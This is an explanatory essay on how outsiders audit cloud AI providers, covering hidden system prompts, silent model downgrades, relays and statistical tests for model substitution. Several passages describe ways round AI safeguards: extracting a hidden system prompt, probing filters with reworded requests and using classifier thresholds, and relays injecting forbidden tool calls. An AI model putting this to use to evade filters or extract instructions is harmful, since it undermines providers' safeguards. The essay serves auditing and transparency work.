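# External Auditing of Cloud AI Providers and the Conflict Between Transparency and Security

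## What cloud AI providers do out of sight, and what outsiders want to check

A cloud AI provider is a company that runs AI models on its own or rented servers and offers access to them over the internet. Most users of advanced models reach them this way, either through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. These users never have the model itself, and they rely on the provider's word about which model answered, what the answer cost, what happened to their text and how carefully the company guards against harm. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing such services, calls this a "trust asymmetry".

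External auditing is the attempt by people outside a cloud AI company to check its claims. This is often difficult because some of the information auditors need is also what a thief, a competitor or an attacker would want.

### The path of one request

When a programmer asks a cloud model why a piece of code fails, the programmer's laptop encrypts the question and sends it to the provider's gateway, the server that receives traffic, decrypts it and passes it to the provider's internal systems. For requests to its US and EU addresses, OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt the traffic inside the chosen region. The programmer sees a working connection and would have to read the API documentation to learn that a second company decrypts the question.

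Next, a router chooses the model. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router in ChatGPT that could send individual messages to a different model when the conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the software blogger Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Users who did not ask got no notice of the switch, according to the news site The Decoder.

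Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, caused a larger controversy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic was silently routing some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. The company had disclosed this, but in a 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. It apologised the day after the release and made the switch visible. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the app now displays a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. For API customers, a blocked request returns a stop reason unless they have set up automatic switching.

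Providers usually put their own instructions, called the system prompt, in front of a user's question before it reaches the model. Anthropic's apps do this at the start of every conversation. For its current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core text, used in some chats with web search turned off, but does not include the others. API customers write their own system prompts, but a provider can add hidden text to those requests too. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 through the API for the current date and got the right one. When he added the instruction "speak french", he got the right date in French, so OpenAI was supplying the date from somewhere and the customer's own prompt did not displace it. Another user extracted a longer version of the hidden text, which included a setting for how wordy answers should be. Willison thought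 it was accurate but could not confirm it. OpenAI does say publicly, in explaining its Model Spec (the rulebook for its models' behaviour), that neither developers nor users can override a small set of rules.

The model then writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words and also the unit of billing. The programmer sees the answer and perhaps a field with the model's name, which the provider fills in. The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay on the server, and the programmer doesn't see the numerical precision at which the provider runs them. Providers often also hide the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five leading reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and in every case the provider hid the full reasoning and charged for it.

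Filters run alongside the model while it does this, and most are classifiers, programs that sort text into acceptable and suspect. Anthropic runs them on every request to its Fable models and on everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the programmer never typed can trigger a block. For its Astra model, OpenAI combines refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it and detection after the fact. It is more conservative with accounts it rates as higher-risk. Anthropic also feeds "account trust signals" into the safeguards on its Opus models. Two customers can therefore get different treatment for the same question, and each sees only their own result.

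The provider also keeps logs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. The logs may hold prompts, answers and classifier results. Approved customers can get zero data retention, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines as keeping no prompts or responses after processing a request. Images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, and OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, with written notice. Customers can't tell from the answers what has been kept, since a service can store every conversation and still return correct responses, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *What the Middleman Delivers*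 (2026).

The last item is the bill, which is the number of tokens multiplied by a listed price. The customer can check the multiplication, but the token count comes from the provider and may include requests that got no answer. Anthropic charges for refusals that come before any output if they are from its classifiers for biology, frontier AI development or distillation (training one model on another's outputs, which copies part of its ability). It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Other refusals that come before any output are free.

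### Four kinds of provider

That path assumed a single company from end to end. Often there are several, and what each can conceal depends on what it holds.

A developer serving its own model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their apps, holds the weights, system prompts, filters, logs and token counts. If it has not released the weights, outsiders have no independent copy to compare with the model being served.

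If a host serves an open-weight model, a swap is easier to detect, because anyone can download the weights. An auditor can run a reference copy and compare answers. Hosts still have reasons to serve something other than the model they advertise. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a host that advertises the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 but answers with the 70-billion-weight version, or that stores the weights in a coarser numerical form (quantization), which saves memory and slightly changes the answers. They acknowledge that some swaps happen only because the advertised model is overloaded.

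Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells other companies' models through its Bedrock service. It runs each developer's models in accounts that it owns and that the developer cannot enter. Customers therefore rely on the developer to provide the model they were promised and on AWS to handle their text properly. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, apart from a temporary exemption for some customers, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only the flagged traffic. It does not share the stored text with Anthropic or OpenAI.

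Companies that pass requests on to other providers are also called routers, like the component inside a single provider's system described above. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains how one such company works. For each model, OpenRouter compares the available endpoints (the addresses where different providers offer the model) by measured price, speed and reliability, then makes a weighted random choice among the best. Two requests for the same model can therefore go to different companies. Customers can restrict the choice by quantization level, though one of the listed levels is "unknown". They can also exclude providers that collect data, but OpenRouter warns that its labels for providers' data policies represent only its "best knowledge".

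A router that handles readable text can also change it. Wu and colleagues tested 20 such services, which they call relays, by sending requests that forbade tool calls, the model outputs that tell the customer's software to run something. Four relays returned tool calls anyway. None did when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, so one clean result is weak evidence of how a relay will behave later. When a request passes through several intermediaries, a customer may detect a fault without being able to tell who caused it.

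### Six claims

Outsiders want to check six things that providers say, or imply, about their service.

- Which model answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) separates the replacement of every answer from "dilution", the replacement of only a fraction. A fault in the serving software can also degrade a model without anyone intending it.
- How the provider configures it. This takes in the system prompt, the numerical precision, the filters and the tool permissions. The right model with altered settings may behave quite differently.
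- What the provider bills. A charge can match the listed price exactly and still rest on a token count that nobody outside can explain.
- What happens to user data: how long the company keeps it, who can read it, and whether the company trains models on it.
- How the company manages risks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort these into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security (theft of a model or of user data, for instance) and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI.
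- What has gone wrong. After an incident in 2026 involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, OpenAI said that its production safeguards had been off for a test and that, judging by later testing, they would have prevented it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) carried the statement. A reader has no means of repeating that later testing.

Model substitution, in which a provider secretly uses a different or altered model, gets much of the technical attention, probably because it leaves statistical traces in the model's answers. Claims about data, risks and incidents mostly concern things that never appear in an answer.

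### Audit, attestation, disclosure and access

In an audit, someone other than the provider tests stated claims or practices against evidence and a standard. By this definition, a customer who compares an endpoint's answers with those of a reference copy, under a fixed decision rule, is doing a small audit. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for more demanding audits with deep and secure access to a company's internal information, and they propose four assurance levels to indicate how far the findings can be relied on. They also distinguish verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or a company.

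Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it has loaded, which a remote party can check. It usually depends on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. Attestation can establish that a server loaded a particular program, but not that the program is any good. Auditors also use the word for their own signed statements, such as a statement that a published summary is fair.

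Disclosures are information that a provider releases itself, by choice or because the law requires it. They include system cards, privacy terms and incident reports. The Fable 5 episode illustrates their limits. Anthropic had disclosed the silent downgrade, but a user would still have seen no sign that their own request had been downgraded.

An auditor's access determines what they can test. With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, as a customer does, but some APIs include more detail in their outputs than others. Some return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token and provide far more information than the text alone. In a March 2025 comparison, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, while Anthropic's returned none. Several large providers removed or restricted a related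 setting after researchers showed that customers could use it to reconstruct a model's full output scores.

Non-public access means access to a company's model weights, logs, raw reasoning, internal documents or staff. Most outside assessments of advanced AI are done without it, according to Brundage and colleagues, and companies that grant it usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

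### Who wants to know

A customer sees only its own traffic and invoices, the narrowest view, but has some of the quickest remedies. It can change provider, dispute a charge, or block forbidden tool calls in its own software instead of relying on a relay to comply with the ban. A hired auditor may see far more and can press the company to fix what it finds, but the contract may limit what it can tell anyone else. Where the law allows, a regulator can demand documents, order changes and impose penalties.

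The public includes researchers, journalists and people who never use the product but are affected by it. It can't compel a company to do anything, but it can embarrass one, which worked within a day in the Fable 5 case. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary to everyone else.

### What providers say they must protect

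Providers give several reasons for holding information back. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, so companies guard them against theft. They also worry about slower copying through a model's outputs, and Anthropic blocks outright any request that tries to extract a Fable model's reasoning. Providers keep the details of safeguards private because attackers could use them to get around the safeguards. A more recent concern is revealing software flaws before they are patched. In testing, OpenAI's Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and chained them together, and in September 2026 the company was still reporting them to the software's maintainers.

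User data needs protection from auditors as well as from thieves, and sometimes from the provider's own safety staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, while OpenAI was testing a system meant to spot misuse across many conversations without letting its employees read them. Trade secrets also need protection. They include a model's architecture and, as Sun and colleagues note, the reasoning strategies and workflows that a competitor could copy from a full record of the model's work.

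The table pairs each claim with a way to test it. Recomputation means rerunning part of the work and comparing the results. A cryptographic proof is a mathematical certificate that a stated computation took place.

| Claim | What outsiders can test alone | What needs the provider's cooperation or a legal order |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answers | Statistical comparison with a reference model | Hardware attestation; cryptographic proof; recomputation, if the weights are closed |
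| How the provider configures it | Probes for hidden instructions; checks on tool permissions | Attestation of the loaded software; auditors who inspect the settings |
| What the provider bills | Comparison of token counts and charges for identical requests | Cryptographic proof or an audit of hidden tokens |
| What happens to user data | Very little | Attestation; auditors on site; regulators' inspections |
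| How the company manages risks | Independent research on the public product | Auditors with non-public access; government review |
| What has gone wrong | Reports from users, researchers and journalists | Auditors who read incident records; disclosure laws |

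## When secrecy makes a system safer and when it protects only the provider

Cryptographers tend to distrust the argument that a safeguard's details must stay private, which they have heard since the nineteenth century. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened Kerckhoffs's principle, as it became known, to "the enemy knows the system".

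A cipher's key is short, and its owner can replace it soon after a leak. The cipher's design sits in every device that uses it, so an enemy will eventually get a copy, and changing the design then means replacing all the devices. Publishing the design also gives friendly experts a chance to find mistakes before an enemy does. Buyers can't judge a secret algorithm, so cryptographers treat one as a warning that the product may be worthless.

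Kerckhoffs's advice amounts to keeping secrets in something small that the owner can change. For a cloud AI provider, this would mean keeping staff passwords secret, while the rules about who may log in to a server should keep intruders out even if they have read them. The weights of a closed model fit this scheme badly. They have to stay secret, as a password does, but changing them after a theft doesn't make the stolen copy useless.

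### How Swire weighs attackers against defenders

Soldiers have the opposite slogan, "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire asked how both slogans could be right, and answered by comparing how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. He ranked each effect only as high or low, which is why *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) called the model "semi-mathematical".

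People who favour open-source software assume that publishing code teaches attackers little, since they can attack the program anyway, and helps defenders a lot, since many of them can help repair it. Military planners assume the reverse. Swire thought that each camp was right about its own circumstances, and that much depends on how often an attacker can try. A pit covered with leaves works on the first person to walk over it, but much less well once that person has told the neighbours. His model therefore includes the number of attacks, how much an attacker learns from each one, whether attackers share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks. Software on the internet faces a great many low-effort attacks by people who share what they learn, so hiding how it works delays them only briefly. Surveillance is at the other extreme, because people who don't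 know that someone is listening learn nothing from it, and the listener gains a great deal from staying hidden.

Cloud AI falls between these. Anyone with an account can send hundreds of versions of a forbidden request and see which ones get through, much as they could test a program at home. But the provider can watch them do it, close the account and change the filter the same night, without waiting for customers to install anything. Secrecy about a filter therefore probably lasts longer than secrecy about a program that attackers can take away and study, though a patient attacker will still learn a lot.

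The same reasoning suggests a security case for Anthropic's silent downgrades of some Fable 5 requests. A person who doesn't know a weaker model has answered won't try a different approach. Anthropic gave up this advantage the day after release, when users complained. Either the advantage was small, or the company decided that its users' trust mattered more.

Swire's paper drew objections as soon as he announced it. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, rejected its conclusion that there is no logical or necessary difference between cybersecurity and physical security. "Do you know if you got hacked today?" he asked, adding that the owner of a stolen chair would know. This difference matters for model weights because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, so the provider may not notice for months. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*,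 objected that Swire treated disclosure as all or nothing, and said that nobody who favours it wants to publish every detail. Byrden seems right, because a provider can publish the existence of a filter and keep its settings private. It therefore makes more sense to argue about particular facts than about openness in general.

### Why AI research may differ from software

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing conclusions from software security. They argued that disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, but that researchers can't assume this for AI research. In their framework, the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders depends partly on whether an adequate defence exists and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the same thing anyway.

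A software company can usually fix a flaw by sending everyone a patch. If a researcher publishes a better way to generate convincing fraudulent messages, no patch can fix the weakness, because it lies in the people who receive them. Defenders may learn as much from the paper as fraudsters do and still have no good use for it.

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about publishing research, however, and their warning applies best to knowledge that makes someone more capable of doing harm. It's a reason to be careful about disclosing a training recipe, or a trick that defeats the safeguards of many models at once, but it has very little bearing on whether a company should disclose how long it keeps its customers' conversations.

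### What providers lose when a secret gets out

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights. Someone who steals them can run the model without the provider's classifiers, account checks or logs, and the provider cannot switch off the copy. Even if the provider trains a new model, at great expense, the stolen one will work as well as before.

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a study describing 38 kinds of attack that a thief might use to get at weights. It also set out five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. RAND presumably made the study public because it expected companies to learn more from it than spies would. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, since the weights stay secret while outside experts can still criticise the general method of guarding them.

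There is also a case for hiding the details of safeguards, though it is weaker than the case for hiding model weights. Attackers who know exactly what a classifier flags need fewer attempts to get past it, so the provider has less time to notice them. One person's successful wording can also spread to thousands of others within hours. The provider can limit the damage by changing the classifier regularly, but it has no similar remedy for stolen weights.

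Unpatched software flaws call for a different kind of secrecy, which is meant to be temporary. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, and they agree on a date to publish the flaw together with its fix. Until then, everyone involved keeps the flaw secret under an embargo, which depends mostly on trust. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) notes that the private reporting page on the code-sharing site GitHub has no field for the embargo date.

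The embargo has to end when the fix comes out, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and quickly work out what was wrong. When the makers of WordPress, the website software, released a security fix on 17 July 2026, the security company Wordfence saw the first probing at 23:29 UTC that day (*wp2shell Aftermath*, 2026).

### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that under the right conditions let an attacker run code on someone else's server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. Nobody knew of a practical way to exploit it. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the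 security team, which decided by consensus, worked on it on and off for months.

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security firm, reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and Wiz, another security firm, reported it on 24 August. The maintainers then worked on a fix in private for about ten weeks.

According to the Foundation, everything went well until two days before the planned release, when the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes what happened next. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies spread after it deleted the original. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. Early that morning Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance to prepare, sent it to its customers before everyone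 else had it. Attackers could then study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by pointing to reports that attacks had already begun. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up. The Foundation had examined several supposed attack programs on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts as early as 17 October. These accounts could both be true, since an attempt can fail. But if the earlier date is right, somebody knew about the flaw before the video appeared.

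The damage was smaller than many people feared. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. A week later, Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, wrote that one monitoring firm had counted six or more successful attacks, and another firm alleged that a Chinese group had broken into servers affiliated with the US government. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, found that attackers had taken over some firewalls but no WordPress sites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted.

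The embargo probably doesn't account for all of this, since administrators patched very quickly and the flaws may have been hard to exploit on most sites. But the ten weeks gave the maintainers time to write and package a fix, which they did not have on 11 August.

The embargo also had weaknesses that would affect an AI company's secrets. The leaks that the Foundation could trace came from firms included in the embargo, so telling each additional firm carried some risk. Calif and OpenAI reported the same fault on the same day, which suggests that a criminal with similar AI tools could have found it too, and that a longer embargo would have been dangerous. The fix also didn't reach everyone, and Greig cites an estimate by Cisco Talos, a security research group, that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive it. The owners of unpatched systems still needed secrecy after 21 October.

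The Foundation's record in the two years before August is worse. It calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames its decision process and a shortage of staff. Nobody seems to have been hiding anything for gain, but hardly anyone outside knew there was a decision to make, so nobody outside was pressing for one. A publication deadline in 2024 might have forced the decision earlier.

### What providers gain when nobody would attack

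Swire returned to the subject in a later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. According to *Swire on Disclosure, Redux* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he argues that an organisation's incentive to disclose depends on two largely independent assessments: whether disclosure helps or hurts security, and whether it helps or hurts the organisation.

The best case against secrecy is that outsiders can't tell whether it protects the system or only the provider. Suppose that a provider's safety filter fails on one request in fifty. The provider gains from hiding this whether or not attackers would use the information, because customers might leave and regulators might ask questions. It can cite security either way, and outsiders have no way to tell whether that reason is sound. The provider's own staff may not be sure either, because people with two reasons to do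 something don't often ask which one is motivating them.

The PHP Foundation confessed, but it would have had trouble telling a false story about the flaws because PHP's code is public and several outside firms knew about them. If a similar fault sat for two years in a cloud AI provider's private code, customers would probably learn when it was discovered only if the provider chose to tell them.

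A company that has spent heavily on a training method has a fair commercial claim to keep it from competitors. But that claim is narrower than a security claim, because it doesn't justify withholding the method from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and doesn't build models. When a company presents a commercial reason as a security reason, it gets the broader protection without having to argue for it. Some secrets serve both commercial and security purposes. Hiding a model's raw reasoning, for instance, makes distillation harder but also prevents customers from checking what they are paying for.

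### Four questions to ask about a secret

Outsiders can't read a provider's motives, but they can ask four questions about the information it withholds. Would an attacker gain from knowing it? Could the provider change it once others know it? Does the need for secrecy expire? Could a smaller audience see it instead of the public?

If the answer to the first question is no, the provider needs a reason other than security to withhold the fact. If the answer is yes, the other three questions determine how strict the secrecy should be and how long it should last. The table applies the questions to eight things a provider might withhold.

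| Item | Would an attacker gain? | Could the provider change it? | Does the need expire? | Could a smaller audience see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, greatly | No, a stolen copy keeps working | Only as freely available models catch up | Yes, on the provider's machines |
| Filter thresholds | Yes, somewhat | Yes, quickly | When the provider changes them | Yes |
| Unpatched flaw | Yes, greatly | Yes, with a patch | Mostly, once users can install the patch | Yes, whoever writes and distributes the patch |
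| Model version | Very little | Yes, by switching models | No real need | No reason to limit it |
| Data-retention rules | Very little | Yes, with notice to customers | No real need | No reason to limit it |
| Count of incidents | Little from a total, more from details | No, the incidents have happened | When the provider has fixed the causes | Yes, for the details |
| Training method | Depends on the method | No | When others discover it | Yes |
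| Scope of an audit | Little | Yes, in the next audit | When auditors have filled the gaps | Yes, for the exact tests |

Keeping a model's weights from the public makes the system safer, but it doesn't require keeping them from auditors, who can test the model on the company's own machines without taking a copy away. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (people hired to attack a company's systems). They suggest that part of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

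A filter threshold is the score at which a classifier blocks a request. Attackers who knew it could adjust their wording until their requests scored just below it, so the number should stay private. The same reasoning doesn't justify hiding the filter's existence or the subjects it covers, or failing to notify users when it blocks their requests.

Providers should publish the model's version and the retention rules. Customers can't hold a provider to a retention rule they haven't seen, and publishing this information gives attackers only small advantages. A trick that defeats one version may fail on the next, so knowing the version saves an attacker some trial and error, and a criminal might benefit from knowing that a provider deletes its logs after 30 days. But a provider has good reason to keep the physical location of the logs secret.

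The two motives for secrecy differ most over the number of incidents. An attacker learns almost nothing from a total of 12, but publishing it may embarrass the provider a good deal. A better objection to publishing totals is that they mislead. A company that looks hard for problems will find more of them, and the total depends heavily on what it counts. Since 1 July, PHP's security team had published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Counting reports instead of confirmed flaws would have given a much worse impression. This is a reason to publish the definition of an incident along with the total. Details of a recent incident can wait until the provider has fixed the cause.

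The scope of an audit should also be public, since readers can't interpret a clean result without knowing what the auditors examined. Publishing a list of what they skipped might suggest targets to an attacker, but it would also put pressure on the company to have those parts examined. The exact test questions are different. Brundage and colleagues want protection against companies gaming the criteria, so auditors may need to keep some tests secret from the provider.

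### Where the questions give no clear answer

The training method is the hardest of the eight to judge. Publishing a technique that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably would help other developers make their models safer, but it might also show attackers what to undo. Publishing one that makes a model more capable could help a hostile government as well as a competitor. The case for secrecy depends largely on whether others are about to discover the same technique, and the provider can only guess at that. It will probably guess in favour of secrecy, because the commercial reward for secrecy is the same either way.

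A model's version, the subjects its filters cover and the date of its last update may each be safe to publish, but together they could help an attacker decide where to start. Assessing each item separately misses this risk. The risk would still be a poor excuse for withholding everything, since a provider could raise the same objection to publishing any fact.

Some flaws are never properly fixed, although the test assumes they will be, as most software flaws are. If a way around a model's safeguards works because of how the model learned, the provider may be able to do little more than block particular wordings. The need for secrecy then has no natural end, and Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about the software comparison apply in full.

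The biggest difficulty is that outsiders often need to see the secret to judge whether disclosing it would help attackers. A smaller group could examine it and report whether the security reason is genuine, but the provider usually decides who is in that group and on what terms they get access. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

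A provider could make its secrecy easier to judge without revealing the secret. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, quotes the notice that PHP's maintainers published the day before their fix. It gave the number of flaws, their severity and the hour of the release, and warned that the release might come sooner if details leaked. It left out what the flaws were and which versions they affected. The next day, anyone could check whether the maintainers had done what they said they would.

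## Testing from outside which model is answering

An outsider can test a model's identity without the provider's permission, but the simplest methods are unreliable. One is to ask the model what it is. When Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models, the models could usually name their family and developer but gave their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" to the system prompt, and the model will usually give that name instead.

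An auditor has to compare whole collections of answers, because a single answer rarely matches one from a reference copy of the same model. A model chooses each token partly at random, but switching off the randomness doesn't solve the problem. When Cai and colleagues tried this with two small models and 100 prompts, no answer from a commercial service exactly matched the local one. Different chips and serving software round numbers slightly differently, and one changed token near the start can change everything after it.

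### Comparing two samples of answers

The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference copy, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint and the reference copy produce every possible answer with the same probability. The auditor rejects it only if the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would easily explain.

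A false alarm occurs when the auditor flags an endpoint that matches the reference. The auditor sets the acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, commonly at 5%. Power is the probability of flagging an endpoint that differs from the reference, and it rises with the size of the difference and the number of answers. A test that never flags anything raises no false alarms but has no power, so an endpoint may pass only because the test is weak.

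In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated the problem as comparing two collections of model outputs. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that other researchers had developed for comparing complicated data.

To calculate it, the auditor first needs a similarity score for any two answers to the same prompt. The next step is to work out the average similarity between pairs of reference answers, between pairs of endpoint answers, and between mixed pairs with one answer from each side. The discrepancy is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third:

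MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are reference answers, y and y′ are endpoint answers, k is the similarity score and E means the average. If both sides run the same model, a reference answer and an endpoint answer are on average as similar as two answers from the same side, so the result is zero.

Suppose a prompt calls for yes or no, and a pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference model answers yes 90% of the time and the endpoint 50%. Two reference answers then match with probability 0.82, two endpoint answers with probability 0.5, and a mixed pair with probability 0.5. The discrepancy is 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.32.

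Because samples are finite, even a faithful endpoint will give a result slightly different from zero. To find out how large a result chance alone can produce, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them randomly into two groups and recalculates the result, perhaps a thousand times. If the original result is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, the auditor flags the endpoint.

Long answers are almost never identical, so a score that counts only exact matches provides very little information from a small sample. Gao and colleagues instead counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. This method needs far fewer answers, but in principle it could measure a discrepancy of zero between two different models.

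### Thirty-one Llama endpoints

In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and collected an average of ten answers per fragment. Their test detected compressed and watermarked versions of a model with a median power of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text.) Replacing the whole model was easier to detect, with a power of 100% for most pairs of models and about 75% for closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

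They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted two levels of numerical precision as faithful and set the false-alarm rate at 1%. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. But Perplexity's answers also varied less than the reference answers did, which could mean that it was running the right model with less randomness. The test can't determine whether this was the cause. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of Together's endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that Together did not see the results before publication.

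### Compressed models and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues studied providers that try harder to hide a substitution. They trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed versions, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmark scores were not much more useful, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% when compressed on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

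The MMD test also did worse than in the earlier paper. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from a compressed version. Gao and colleagues' median also covered watermarks and coarser compression, which may explain part of the gap. For larger models, the test worked until the provider mixed the two versions. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed model, power fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

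The way the MMD is calculated makes this kind of result likely. Suppose a share r of the answers comes from a substitute and the rest from the advertised model. In the yes-or-no example, the endpoint answers yes with probability 0.9 − 0.4r, so its probabilities of yes and no each differ from the reference by 0.4r. The MMD squares these differences and adds them, giving a discrepancy of 0.32r². The discrepancy is also proportional to r² for longer answers. Each model has an average set of features, and mixing in a share r of the substitute's answers shifts the endpoint's average by r times the distance between the two models' averages. Squaring that shift gives the factor of r².

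For an endpoint close to the reference, the random error in the estimated discrepancy is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers. The discrepancy must clearly exceed this error for the auditor to detect it, so the number of answers needed grows roughly as 1/r². The table assumes that 250 answers are enough to detect a complete swap.

| Share of answers from the substitute (r) | Discrepancy in the example | Answers needed |
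|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0032 | 25,000 |

A provider that replaces a tenth of its answers keeps a tenth of the savings, but the auditor needs a hundred times as many requests to detect the substitution. On the most expensive endpoint that Gao and colleagues tested, the Wikipedia audit cost 14 cents, so the larger audit would cost $14. The main obstacles are that its 25,000 requests to continue fragments of Wikipedia would take a while to send and would be easy for the provider to notice.

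### Faithful endpoints that fail the test

The null hypothesis requires the endpoint to match the reference exactly, and many endpoints that serve the right model don't. The host may store the weights at a different precision, add its own system prompt, or apply a penalty for repeating words. It may choose a different temperature, the setting that controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. Its chips and software may also round numbers differently. Collecting more answers makes these differences easier to detect, so an auditor who collected enough would flag nearly all of these hosts.

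Innocent mistakes can have larger effects. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce the tool-calling performance of the Kimi K2 model on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The engineer had the genuine weights and every reason to run them well, but still had to debug the setup. The resulting advice was to use versions of the model with updated chat templates, the formatting rules that turn a conversation into the text given to the model.

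Mei, Tian and colleagues started from this problem when they designed the test in *API-TAIL* (October 2026). They counted an audit method as valid only if it flagged each faithful endpoint in at most 10% of audits, whatever settings the host had chosen. Their null hypothesis is therefore the broader one that the endpoint runs the advertised model under some legitimate configuration unknown to the auditor.

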